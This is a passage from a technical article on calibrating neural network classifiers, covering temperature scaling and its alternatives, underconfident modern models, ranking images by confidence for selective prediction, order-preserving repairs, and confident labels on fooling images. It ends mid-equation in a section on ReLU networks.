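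In the example above, the network with a gap of 4 and an accuracy of 90 percent needs a temperature of $4/\log 9$, about 1.82, which lowers its confidence from 98 percent to 90. Real networks produce many different gaps, and the method divides them all by the same temperature. At 1.82, predictions with a gap of 2 get a confidence of 75 percent, which is right only if three quarters of them are correct. Nothing guarantees that, yet the method worked remarkably well. After Guo and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, its reliability diagram lay close to the diagonal in every bin. The network's gaps must already have been roughly proportional to the right ones, but too large by a common factor.

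The temperature $T$ is easy to fit because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the average loss is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum whenever the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out images. At the minimum, the observed cross-entropy equals the cross-entropy expected under the rescaled probabilities. If the network makes no mistakes on those images, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the probability of the top class approaches 1 for every image. This is a real risk when the held-out set is small. One precaution they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that rescaling can never raise confidence.

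Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes on an image, but it can change a class's average probability across images. Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 on one image and 0.26 on each of two others, for an average of 0.50. A temperature of 2 changes these probabilities to 0.875 and 0.372, which raises the average to 0.54. Mattei and Loureiro warn about this effect because people tend to assume that a higher temperature evens everything out.

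The idea is much older than neural network calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test forecasts of yes-or-no events. Cox's test in effect multiplies the forecaster's log-odds by a constant $\beta$, which is $1/T$ in today's notation, and checks whether the best-fitting $\beta$ differs from 1. If $\beta$ is above 1, Cox wrote, the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". If $\beta$ is below 1, they vary too much, as Guo and colleagues found with image classifiers. Medical researchers still use versions of the test to check clinical prediction models.

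### The only linear repair that never changes a prediction

Guo and colleagues also tried corrections with more parameters. Matrix scaling replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, so each class's new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant. Both include temperature scaling as a special case, yet neither did better overall on the images. The fitted multipliers in vector scaling were nearly equal, so it amounted to temperature scaling. Matrix scaling raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 25.49 percent, which isn't surprising, since its 10,100 parameters were fitted on 5,000 held-out images. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

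The extra freedom can also change predictions. If vector scaling adds 0.3 to the logit for "wolf" and leaves the others alone, every photograph on which "husky" came first and "wolf" trailed it by less than 0.3 is reclassified as "wolf". Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear repair that never changes a prediction. Their proof requires $Wz + b$ to have the same top class as $z$ for every possible list of logits, with ties preserved, and then applies this requirement to a few simple lists.

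If all the logits are zero, all classes tie, so they must still tie afterwards. The output is then just $b$, so the constants in $b$ are all equal.

Now take three classes $i$, $j$ and $k$, give each a logit of 1 and give any other class 0. Classes $i$ and $k$ tie at the top, so their new logits must be equal:

$$w_{ii} + w_{ij} + w_{ik} = w_{ki} + w_{kj} + w_{kk}.$$

If the logit of $j$ drops to 0, classes $i$ and $k$ still tie, and $w_{ii} + w_{ik} = w_{ki} + w_{kk}$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $w_{ij} = w_{kj}$. The old logit of $j$ therefore contributes equally to the new logits of all the other classes. Giving every class a logit of 1 shows that each class's weight on its own logit exceeds this common contribution by the same amount, $\beta$. Giving a logit of 1 to one class alone shows that $\beta$ is positive. (With two classes a shorter version of the argument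 works.) Each new logit is then

$$z_i' = \beta z_i + c,$$

where $c$ may depend on the image but is the same for all of its classes. It is an offset, so softmax ignores it and only the multiplication by $\beta$ remains.

A linear repair that preserves the top class for every possible list of logits must therefore preserve the entire class order. The theorem doesn't rule out a matrix that changes the order but leaves every prediction unchanged on the images that actually occur, because the lists of logits on which it would change the top class might never come up. The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear repairs, including those that choose a different temperature for each image.

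A repair that preserves predictions is not necessarily the best one. For example, correcting for a change in base rates should change some predictions. Temperature scaling can't make that correction, however much data one has for fitting.

### Newer networks and underconfidence

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, although for a few years calibration had seemed to worsen as accuracy improved. These families included the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses the convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) found in ResNets.

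Within most families, the larger models still had a higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, but they were also more accurate. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than ResNets from the BiT family, and changing the size of a BiT model couldn't close the gap. The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the gap either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and after temperature scaling the smaller model had an ECE of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 percent respectively. Longer training made models more accurate but worse calibrated, which is consistent with logits growing during training. Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture mattered most.

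*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reported that many of the best models of its time, including vision transformers and their variants, tended instead to be underconfident, and that existing calibration methods could make this worse. The risk is particularly high for methods that only lower a network's confidence.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the same pattern in three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which were all trained on a large image collection before ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2 percent of ImageNet test images and had an ECE of 9.4 percent. An older vision transformer was right on 81.8 percent and had an ECE of 3.8 percent. ConvNeXt's ECE was also worse than that of the ImageNet networks of 2017, but its confidence was too low rather than too high. When confidence is used to decide which images a doctor should check, underconfidence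 sends the doctor too many images, whereas overconfidence leaves some errors unchecked.

Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence, with a temperature below 1. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 to 1.6 percent and the vision transformer's from 3.8 to 2.1 percent, leaving ConvNeXt, the newer model, better calibrated. Forbidding temperatures below 1 as a precaution would have left ConvNeXt underconfident. Temperature scaling barely changed the calibration of another model, the Swin Transformer, so the gaps between its logits were evidently not all wrong by the same factor.

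No one has established why the newer models are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, the amount and variety of training data, and training methods such as heavy data augmentation as possible causes, but they did not separate the effects of each. Their ImageNet comparison has only six models, which differ in many ways at once. They also count the vision transformer among the older, typically overconfident models, while *Two Sides of Miscalibration* puts it with the underconfident ones. A network's architecture is therefore a poor guide to whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and it is safest to measure this directly.

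Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to medical images (breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans), using datasets of 780 to more than 109,000 images. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, so a hospital couldn't have picked the best calibrated model from the ImageNet results. Temperature scaling helped with the skin lesions about as much as it had with everyday photographs, but less with the other three kinds of image.

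### Which repairs work best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of calibration repairs so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment fits the repairs to one model's predictions on held-out cases from one dataset, then tests them on other cases. The great majority use tables of data, such as medical or financial records, and only 41 use images.

Berta and colleagues rank repairs by how much they lower the Brier score rather than by ECE, because a repair can achieve a low ECE by destroying information. In the extreme case, a repair could assign the overall class frequencies to every image. The Brier score for one prediction is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The average score has one part that reflects miscalibration and another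 that reflects how poorly the predictions separate the classes. A repair uses only the network's output, so it can't reduce the second part, though it can increase it. If the score falls, calibration must have improved by more than any loss of separation.

The table shows average results from 20 experiments on image datasets with up to 200 classes, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, skin lesions and retinal scans. Positive numbers are improvements.

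| Repair | Fall in Brier score (× 100) | Fall in ECE (percentage points) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 8.87 | +0.83 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 8.52 | +0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Histogram with equally filled bins | −5.10 | 6.69 | −10.92 |
| Matrix scaling | −10.12 | −4.21 | −4.39 |

Structured matrix scaling ranked first. It has as many constants as ordinary matrix scaling, but it penalises large corrections, with a strength that depends on the number of classes and held-out cases. The matrix scaling tested by Guo and colleagues failed because it overfitted, and with a suitable penalty the same formula beats temperature scaling. Temperature scaling still reduces ECE by nearly as much, and Brier score by about four fifths as much, so the common scale of the logits accounts for most of the miscalibration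 in the top class's confidence. The other methods gain mainly by correcting particular classes, which also changes some predictions for the better.

The histogram method sorts each class's probabilities into about ten bins and replaces them with the frequency observed in each bin. Its row shows why Berta and colleagues distrust ECE, because the ECE improved while the classifier lost almost eleven points of accuracy. On ImageNet, the method lowered the ECE by 2.84 points and the accuracy by 73.73 points. Each of the 1,000 classes accounts for about one image in 1,000, and a class's top bin holds about a tenth of the images, so even if all the true examples of the class land there, they make up only about 1 percent of the bin. A typical image ends up with about a hundred classes at roughly 1 percent each, and these probabilities no longer show which class the network had ranked first.

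Every form of matrix scaling is impractical with 1,000 classes because it has too many constants. Ensemble temperature scaling did best on ImageNet. It averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled probabilities and an equal probability for every class, using fitted weights. Because this is not a linear operation on the logits, it can improve on temperature scaling without changing any predictions. Plain temperature scaling, which has only one constant, came third of the nine methods that could run.

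Large, correctable miscalibration appeared mainly in the image classifiers. On tabular data with two classes and older kinds of model, no correction consistently improved the predictions. On tabular data with several classes and recent models, the best correction lowered the Brier score by only 0.0003 on average, and most corrections made it worse.

### Raw logits against log-probabilities

Berta and colleagues also tested whether the offset of the logits contains anything useful for calibration. The logarithm of a softmax probability is

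$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right),$$

so a list of log-probabilities has the same gaps as the raw logits but has lost the original offset. If the offset helped, repairs fitted on raw logits should do better than the same repairs fitted on log-probabilities.

Recalibrating with raw logits worked no better than using log-probabilities. For temperature scaling the choice can't matter, because the offset shared by all the logits cancels, and the Brier scores agreed to the fifth decimal place. Vector and matrix scaling could use the offset, but the researchers found no difference distinguishable from noise on the 20 image experiments. On ImageNet, vector scaling did much worse with raw logits and never improved on the original network. Berta and colleagues also computed log-probabilities directly from the logits, which avoids the rounding that occurs when softmax produces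 values very close to 0 or 1. The results matched those from ordinary log-probabilities, which suggests that the offset, rather than rounding, caused the difference.

Suppose, for example, that vector scaling multiplies one class's logit by 1.0 and another's by 1.1. If an image has an offset of 10 on every logit, the offset adds 10 to the first scaled logit and 11 to the second, which changes the gap between them by 1. An image with the same original gaps but no offset gets no such shift. A fit with 1,000 multipliers can go wrong in this way in many places.

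The test covers three repairs, and only eight of the experiments used ImageNet. Within those limits, it supports the stronger half of the case against raw values, which is that a logit's absolute level doesn't help estimate the class's probability, even if it may help recognise images that belong to no class. The test isn't evidence against the usefulness of the gaps between logits, since the log-probabilities preserve all of them.

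### When the images change

A fitted temperature corrects a classifier's confidence on images like those used to fit it. Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test images all came from the same source, so their results don't cover images taken under different conditions, such as through a dirty lens.

Researchers usually study calibration on changed images with variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds blur, fog, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them. Minderer and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the corruption increased, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other model families. Temperature scaling on clean images did not remove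 this difference. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on changed images, but worse calibrated on clean ones.

In the experiments of Hekler and colleagues, the ECE of the underconfident models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, fell as ImageNet-C became more severe, even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2 it fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the ECE of the three older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Corruption tends to reduce accuracy more than confidence. This widens the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident network but at first narrows it in an underconfident one, so the lower ECE is partly luck.

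Temperature scaling corrects a network's average confidence on clean images, but its confidence still falls less than its accuracy when the images are degraded. Suppose an underconfident network is right on 86 percent of clean images with an average confidence of 77 percent, and a temperature below 1 raises that confidence to 86 percent. On foggy images, its accuracy drops to 60 percent. Its average confidence on them is 62 percent without temperature scaling, which is nearly right, but might be 72 percent with it, which is clearly overconfident.

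Hekler and colleagues observed this in EVA. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with no repair, and the more elaborate repairs also raised it. Even on ImageNet-V2, where the change is moderate, EVA was better calibrated without any repair. The repairs worked well for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but made its calibration worse on ImageNet-A. The older ResNet and vision transformer benefited from repair on both datasets, because a temperature above 1 lowers confidence, as changed images require, though not by enough. The newer models still had a lower ECE after repair than the older ones, including on the hardest images.

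This advantage did not carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, made more errors and had a higher ECE. They infer that the earlier robustness came from extensive training on similar images, not from the architecture. Minderer and colleagues had leaned towards architecture, based on a more controlled experiment, but they used a different family of models and mostly clean images. Neither study settles the question, because moving to skin lesions changes the task and the amount of data as well as the kind of image.

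A temperature fitted on clean images thus tends to be too low for changed ones, and whether it is still better than no correction depends on the model and on how much the images have changed. Liu and colleagues mention a remedy from earlier work, altering the held-out images before fitting the correction, which requires some idea of what the changes will be. If labelled images from the new conditions are available, one can fit the temperature again on those. Otherwise, a low ECE on the original test set is only weak evidence that the new confidences are well calibrated. The class order is also less reliable on changed images, because the top class is wrong more often.

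## Ranking images by how confident the classifier is

A classifier that gets one image in five wrong can still be useful if its mistakes are among the predictions it is least confident about. A hospital could then accept the confident predictions and have a doctor look at the rest. This approach, called selective prediction, requires that correct predictions tend to rank above mistakes when images are ordered by confidence, but the probabilities don't have to be calibrated.

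The share of images that the classifier answers is its coverage, and its error rate on those images is its selective risk. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its error rate is about 5 percent when it answers all the test images, and 0.5 percent when it answers only the 80 percent it is most confident about.

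The curve doesn't have to rise steadily. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the ones at 0.80 and 0.60 are wrong. The error rate is zero for the top two predictions, 1/3 for the top three, 1/4 for the top four and 2/5 for all five.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking in one number. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake, with ties counting as half. The five predictions above form six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. Medical studies more often use AUROC to measure how well a score separates patients who have a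 disease from those who don't, and a classifier can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other.

Even perfect calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95 percent of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40 percent of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, while model B has an ECE of 0.4 and an AUROC of 1. An investor who acted only on model B's predictions with a confidence of 0.6 would never be wrong. Recalibration could also correct model B's confidence by changing 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0, but it could not make model A's confidence distinguish mistakes from correct predictions.

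If softmax gave the true probability of every class, ranking by confidence would be the best way to choose which images the classifier should label. This result is known as Chow's rule. Real networks only approximate those probabilities.

### How temperature can reverse the order of two images

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how the images rank by confidence, even though the order of the classes within each image stays the same. For example, an image with logits 2, 0.9 and −10 can switch places in the ranking with one whose logits are 2, 0 and 0.

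| Temperature | Confidence, logits 2, 0.9, −10 | Confidence, logits 2, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

At a temperature of 1, the runner-up matters most, and the classifier is less confident on the first image because the runner-up is closer to the top class there. At a temperature of 4, the classes further down also matter, and the classifier is more confident on the first image. Only one other class is close to the top there, since the third class has just $e^{-3}$, or 5 percent, of the top class's probability. On the second image, two classes each have 61 percent of the top class's probability. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.3, which is ordinary for an overconfident network.

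As the temperature rises further, $e^{z/T}$ approaches $1 + z/T$, and the confidence with $K$ classes approaches

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar z}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the image's logits. The ranking then depends on how far the top logit lies above the average, which is 4.4 for the first image and 1.3 for the second. At very low temperatures it depends only on the gap to the runner-up. Neither ranking is right in general, and only labelled images can show which one puts more of the mistakes at the bottom.

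With two classes, changing the temperature cannot reverse the ranking, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. In an extreme example, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature of about 47.9 to a language model's stated confidence in its answers to medical questions, treating each answer as either correct or incorrect. This compressed stated confidences between 0.5 and 1 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62 but left the risk–coverage curve unchanged.

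*Safety-Flag* (2026) found the same for language models that moderate content. Temperature scaling improved their calibration but left the ranking of items, and therefore the risk at each coverage, unchanged. When each model answered only the half of the items it was most confident about, its error rate was 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points lower than with a random half. The size of this reduction depended on how well the model ranked its errors, rather than on its overall accuracy or ECE.

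### ImageNet classifiers that rank their mistakes badly

Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, using softmax confidence to rank the images. A large vision transformer had the best AUROC, 0.885. One vision transformer was 99 percent accurate on the 47 percent of images it was most confident about, and 95 percent accurate on the top 80 percent. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95 percent accuracy however few of its most confident predictions were counted, even though it was more accurate overall than a smaller transformer that could.

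For most of these networks, answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be correct on average, but the strength of this relationship varies widely. A low ECE does not reliably indicate a strong relationship. Across all the models, better calibration was only moderately associated with better ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between ECE and AUROC. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 models of a transformer family called XCiT, so the XCiT models that ranked images better tended to be worse calibrated.

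Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking as well as the calibration, which is possible because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The ranking tended to improve for models that needed a temperature below 1 and to get slightly worse for models that needed one above 1.

A low temperature can improve the ranking. Suppose that on one image the top logit leads each of the 999 others by 8. On another it leads the runner-up by only 1.5 and the remaining 998 by 15. The confidence is 0.75 on the first image and 0.82 on the second, because the 999 small probabilities on the first image add up to a quarter of the total. If the network gives every class a little probability whatever the image, that quarter tells us almost nothing about this one, and the close runner-up on the second image is a better sign that the classifier may be wrong. A temperature of 0.5 nearly eliminates the small probabilities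 and changes the confidences to 0.9999 and 0.95, so the first image now ranks higher.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tried to repair bad rankings using only the logits. They tested 84 ImageNet classifiers. The error rate of one, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never fell below 5 percent, however few images it classified. When it classified only a small share of the images, raising the confidence threshold increased the error rate, because its most confident predictions were wrong more often than slightly less confident ones.

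Their most effective repair subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from each logit, and then divides the top logit by a measure of how large all the logits are:

$$\text{score} = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar z}{\left(\sum_i |z_i - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

A larger $p$ makes the denominator depend more on the few logits furthest from the average. Cattelan and Silva chose $p$ on held-out images, and fewer than 500 were enough for nearly the best result. The table gives the ranking error they measured for several scores, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is as bad as a random one. VGG16 is an older, less accurate network whose confidence already ranked images well.

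| Score used to rank the images | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Same, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Same, temperature fitted for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Raw top logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised top logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The raw top logit was the worst score for both networks. This agrees with *CalArena*, which found that the offset of the logits is useless for calibration. The gap between the top two logits was far better, and for EfficientNet-V2-XL it beat softmax confidence by a wide margin. The normalised score ignores both the offset and the scale, since doubling all of an image's logits doubles both the numerator and the denominator. It gave the best ranking for EfficientNet-V2-XL, so that ranking used only the proportions of the gaps, not their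 size. For VGG16 the normalised score was slightly worse than softmax confidence, so the size of that network's gaps probably carried some information about its mistakes.

The temperature that was best for calibration removed only about a fifth of EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking error, while a temperature chosen for ranking removed more than half. Normalisation removed 62 percent. With normalisation, the model could answer 55.3 percent of images with an error rate of 2 percent, a rate it couldn't reach before at any coverage.

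Cattelan and Silva considerably improved the ranking for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the rest, softmax confidence was already as good as anything they tried. With the improved rankings, a classifier's performance at selective prediction depended almost entirely on its accuracy. The logits of the networks that had ranked images badly evidently contained the information needed to rank them well, but softmax had combined it poorly.

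Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to cause the poor rankings, but their experiments contradicted this. Networks with very high confidences tended to rank images well, and the ones that benefited from repair tended to be underconfident. The researchers suspect training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. These methods are common in recent networks, but the researchers did not test them separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

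### Limits of recalibrating a ranking

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far a classifier's curve falls short of a perfect ranking. A classifier with 80 percent accuracy that ranked every correct prediction above every mistake could answer 80 percent of the images without an error. At 90 percent coverage, its accuracy would be 80/90, or 89 percent. We shouldn't expect a real classifier to reach this, partly because some labels can't be predicted from the image, but part of the shortfall comes from putting images in the wrong order.

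If a repair replaces each confidence with an increasing function of that confidence, the classifier accepts the same images at any given coverage, so this part of the shortfall stays the same. Temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are three or more classes, because the new confidence depends on all the logits and not only on the old confidence. But Rabanser and Papernot found that, on three networks trained on CIFAR-100, it improved the ECE considerably and left the ranking almost unchanged.

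This seems to conflict with the large improvements that Galil and colleagues reported, but the direction of the correction may explain the difference. Their improvements came mainly from networks with temperatures below 1. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-100 are usually overconfident and need a temperature above 1, while many ImageNet models are underconfident and have more to gain from the correction.

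Averaging the probabilities of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most in the CIFAR-100 experiments. The average reflects whether the networks agree, which no single network's logits can show. If each network is confident but they disagree about the class, the average confidence is low. This method requires training and running five networks instead of one.

To test whether a ranking can still improve, Rabanser and Papernot also train a second model to predict, from the image or the network's internal signals, whether the classifier will be right. If this model identifies mistakes better than the classifier's confidence does, the confidence is ranking some images wrongly. In their experiments, the second model's predictions were reliable only for the ensembles and for networks trained with a method that gradually corrects doubtful labels, the same two approaches that improved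 the ranking.

### Repairs that keep the class order on every image

Temperature scaling is the only linear repair that never changes a prediction, but nonlinear repairs can also preserve the class order, and they can change the logits in many more ways. *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) describes all the continuous ones. Such a repair sorts an image's logits, replaces each gap between neighbouring logits with another positive gap, keeps any ties, and returns the new logits to their classes. The new gaps can depend on all the logits. These are the only continuous repairs that keep the top prediction, the top two, the top three and so on unchanged for every input.

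A simpler subfamily applies one increasing function to every logit. Rahimi and colleagues showed that these repairs are also "inter order-preserving": if every logit of one image is at least as high as the corresponding logit of another, this remains true after the repair. Despite its name, this property doesn't guarantee that images keep their ranking by confidence. Temperature scaling has the property but still reverses the two images in the example above.

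Zhan and Shen (2026) found in *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* that using one function for all images can be too restrictive. They took the CIFAR-100 test images for which a 50-layer ResNet's top logit was between 10 and 11, and split them at the median gap between the two largest probabilities. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 18.1 percentage points in the half with the smaller gap and by 4.3 points in the other half. The halves therefore differed in accuracy by 13.8 points more than they differed in confidence, even though their top logits were nearly the same.

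Zhan and Shen's solution gives each image its own increasing function. It replaces each logit $z_i$ with

$$\alpha\,\bigl(z_i + h(z_i; v)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number, $v$ contains the image's two largest softmax probabilities, and $h$ is a small neural network fitted on held-out images. All the classes of one image share the same $v$, so they share the same function.

To preserve the class order, Zhan and Shen limit how steeply $h$ can change. If two logits differ by $d$, their values of $h$ can differ by at most $0.99d$. The correction can therefore cancel at most 99 percent of the gap, so the class with the larger logit stays ahead. With $\alpha = 2$, a gap of 1 ends up between 0.02 and 3.98. The guarantee holds for every input, including ones unlike the held-out images.

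The table shows the average ECE over ten runs. InvLT, an earlier method by Zhan, Shen and a colleague, learns one curve for all images.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13% | 11.77% | 12.80% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.96% | 4.44% | 3.97% |
| Separate temperature for each image | 0.87% | 4.32% | 3.92% |
| InvLT | 0.69% | 3.43% | 0.41% |
| Separate curve for each image | 0.60% | 1.89% | 0.39% |

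Giving each image its own temperature hardly helped, because a temperature scales all the gaps between an image's logits by the same factor. A curve can change the gaps among the leading classes differently from those among lower-ranked classes. On ImageNet this flexibility accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and a single curve shared by all images was practically as good as separate curves. Separate curves mattered more on CIFAR-100. When Zhan and Shen removed $v$ from their method, so that all images shared a curve, the ECE rose from 1.89 to 2.46 percent, still lower than InvLT's.

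Zhan and Shen measured calibration but did not measure how well the new confidences rank the images. Because each image gets its own curve, the method can reorder the images by confidence even with two classes, which may improve or worsen the ranking.

InvLT should also preserve the class order, but its training only penalises curves that fail to increase. In four of ten ImageNet runs, the fitted curve fell over a range containing 32 to 55 percent of the test logits, which reversed the order of many classes. The predictions stayed the same because the reversals affected only logits between −0.7 and 0, while every top logit was above 4.3. The ECE of these runs was as low as that of the others. A requirement that one unlikely class score above another could therefore fail after such a repair, and checking the accuracy and ECE would not reveal the failure.

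Histogram binning can even change the top class, as it did in *CalArena*. In Zhan and Shen's experiments, it raised the test error from 20.78 to 22.22 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 17.74 to 19.86 percent on ImageNet. It also makes the ranking of images by confidence worse. Rabanser and Papernot point out that all images in a bin get the same confidence, so images within a bin can only be chosen at random for selective prediction.

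### Deferring parts of an eye scan

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied networks that label every pixel in a photograph of the retina as blood vessel or background. The aim was to send the most doubtful pixels to a human reviewer. Maganti compared two measures of doubt. The first was how much the network's answers disagreed across 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off. The second was how much its answers for each pixel varied across six flipped or rotated versions of the photograph.

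Both approaches were equally well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.035, and about equally good at separating vessels from background. But the rotated photographs were much better for detecting misclassified pixels, with an AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.722 for the random runs. When Maganti deferred the most doubtful quarter of the pixels in each photograph, the error rate on the rest fell from 6.6 to 3.8 percent with the random runs, and from 6.4 to 1.3 percent with the rotated photographs.

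Temperature scaling left both AUROCs unchanged and did not improve deferral. This is weak evidence for Maganti's conclusion that better calibration doesn't produce better deferral, because the networks were already well calibrated and temperature scaling raised the ECE slightly, to 0.043 and 0.039. With only two classes, it also couldn't have changed the order of the pixels by confidence. The comparison between the two measures of doubt is much better evidence that calibration and ranking are separate.

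The rankings stayed fairly reliable on photographs from other sources. On two datasets with different cameras and patients, one of them of children's eyes, the overlap between predicted and true vessels fell by six to seven percentage points, but the AUROC for finding errors stayed above 0.83. Cattelan and Silva likewise found that rankings on altered ImageNet photographs got worse by about as much as the fall in accuracy would predict, and that their repairs still helped.

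Even a ranking that survives such changes may leave many images for people to classify. In Cattelan and Silva's study, a 50-layer ResNet was right on 80.8 percent of clean images, but on only 58.9 percent at the second of five levels of corruption. To regain its original accuracy, it could answer only the top 52 percent of the corrupted images when they were ranked by softmax confidence, or the top 59 percent when they were ranked by the normalised score.

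## Confident answers to images that belong to no class

So far, every image has belonged to one of the classifier's classes, even if fog or blur made it hard to recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that belonged to no class but still received a confident label. They tested two convolutional networks, LeNet, trained on handwritten digits, and AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their evolutionary search stored the image with the highest softmax probability found so far for each class. At each step, it changed one of these images at random and ran the network on the result. The new image replaced the stored image for any class in which it had a higher probability.

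Within 50 generations, every run of the search had produced patterns resembling television static that LeNet labelled as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence. Static worked less well on AlexNet, where the median confidence across classes was only 22 percent after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99 percent. When the search used patterns with repeated and symmetrical shapes instead, the median reached 88 percent after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". The search did worst on cats and dogs, perhaps because ImageNet has so many breeds that a pattern suggesting one also suggests others, and softmax divides the probability among them.

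Averaging several networks helps to rank ordinary mistakes, but it did not stop the search. For 231 classes, the search still found images with at least 90 percent confidence when averaged across three different networks. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. Fifteen rounds of retraining gave LeNet no protection, because each new search found new patterns. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88 to 12 percent. But the retrained AlexNet also assigned the fooling class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator. It had learned to detect the generator's style, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would reject other kinds of unfamiliar image.

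### Why softmax cannot answer "none of these"

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the listed classes, so each class's probability is relative to the others. An image with weak evidence for "starfish" and weaker evidence for everything else can get a high probability for "starfish". Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write the output as $p(y \mid x, y \in \mathcal{C})$, the probability of each class given that the image belongs to one of the known classes $\mathcal{C}$. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a photograph shows any listed animal, but if it does, the animal is certainly a husky. The correct softmax probability for "husky" is then 1. Someone who wants to know whether the image belongs to any listed class needs a separate score.

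Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the fooling images exist because a classifier learns boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains training images, and an image far from the boundary can get high confidence even if it looks like nothing in the training set. A model that also estimated $p(x)$, how likely an image is to occur, could lower its confidence for such images.

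### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks this happens in almost every direction. The networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the logit of class $k$ is

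$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$
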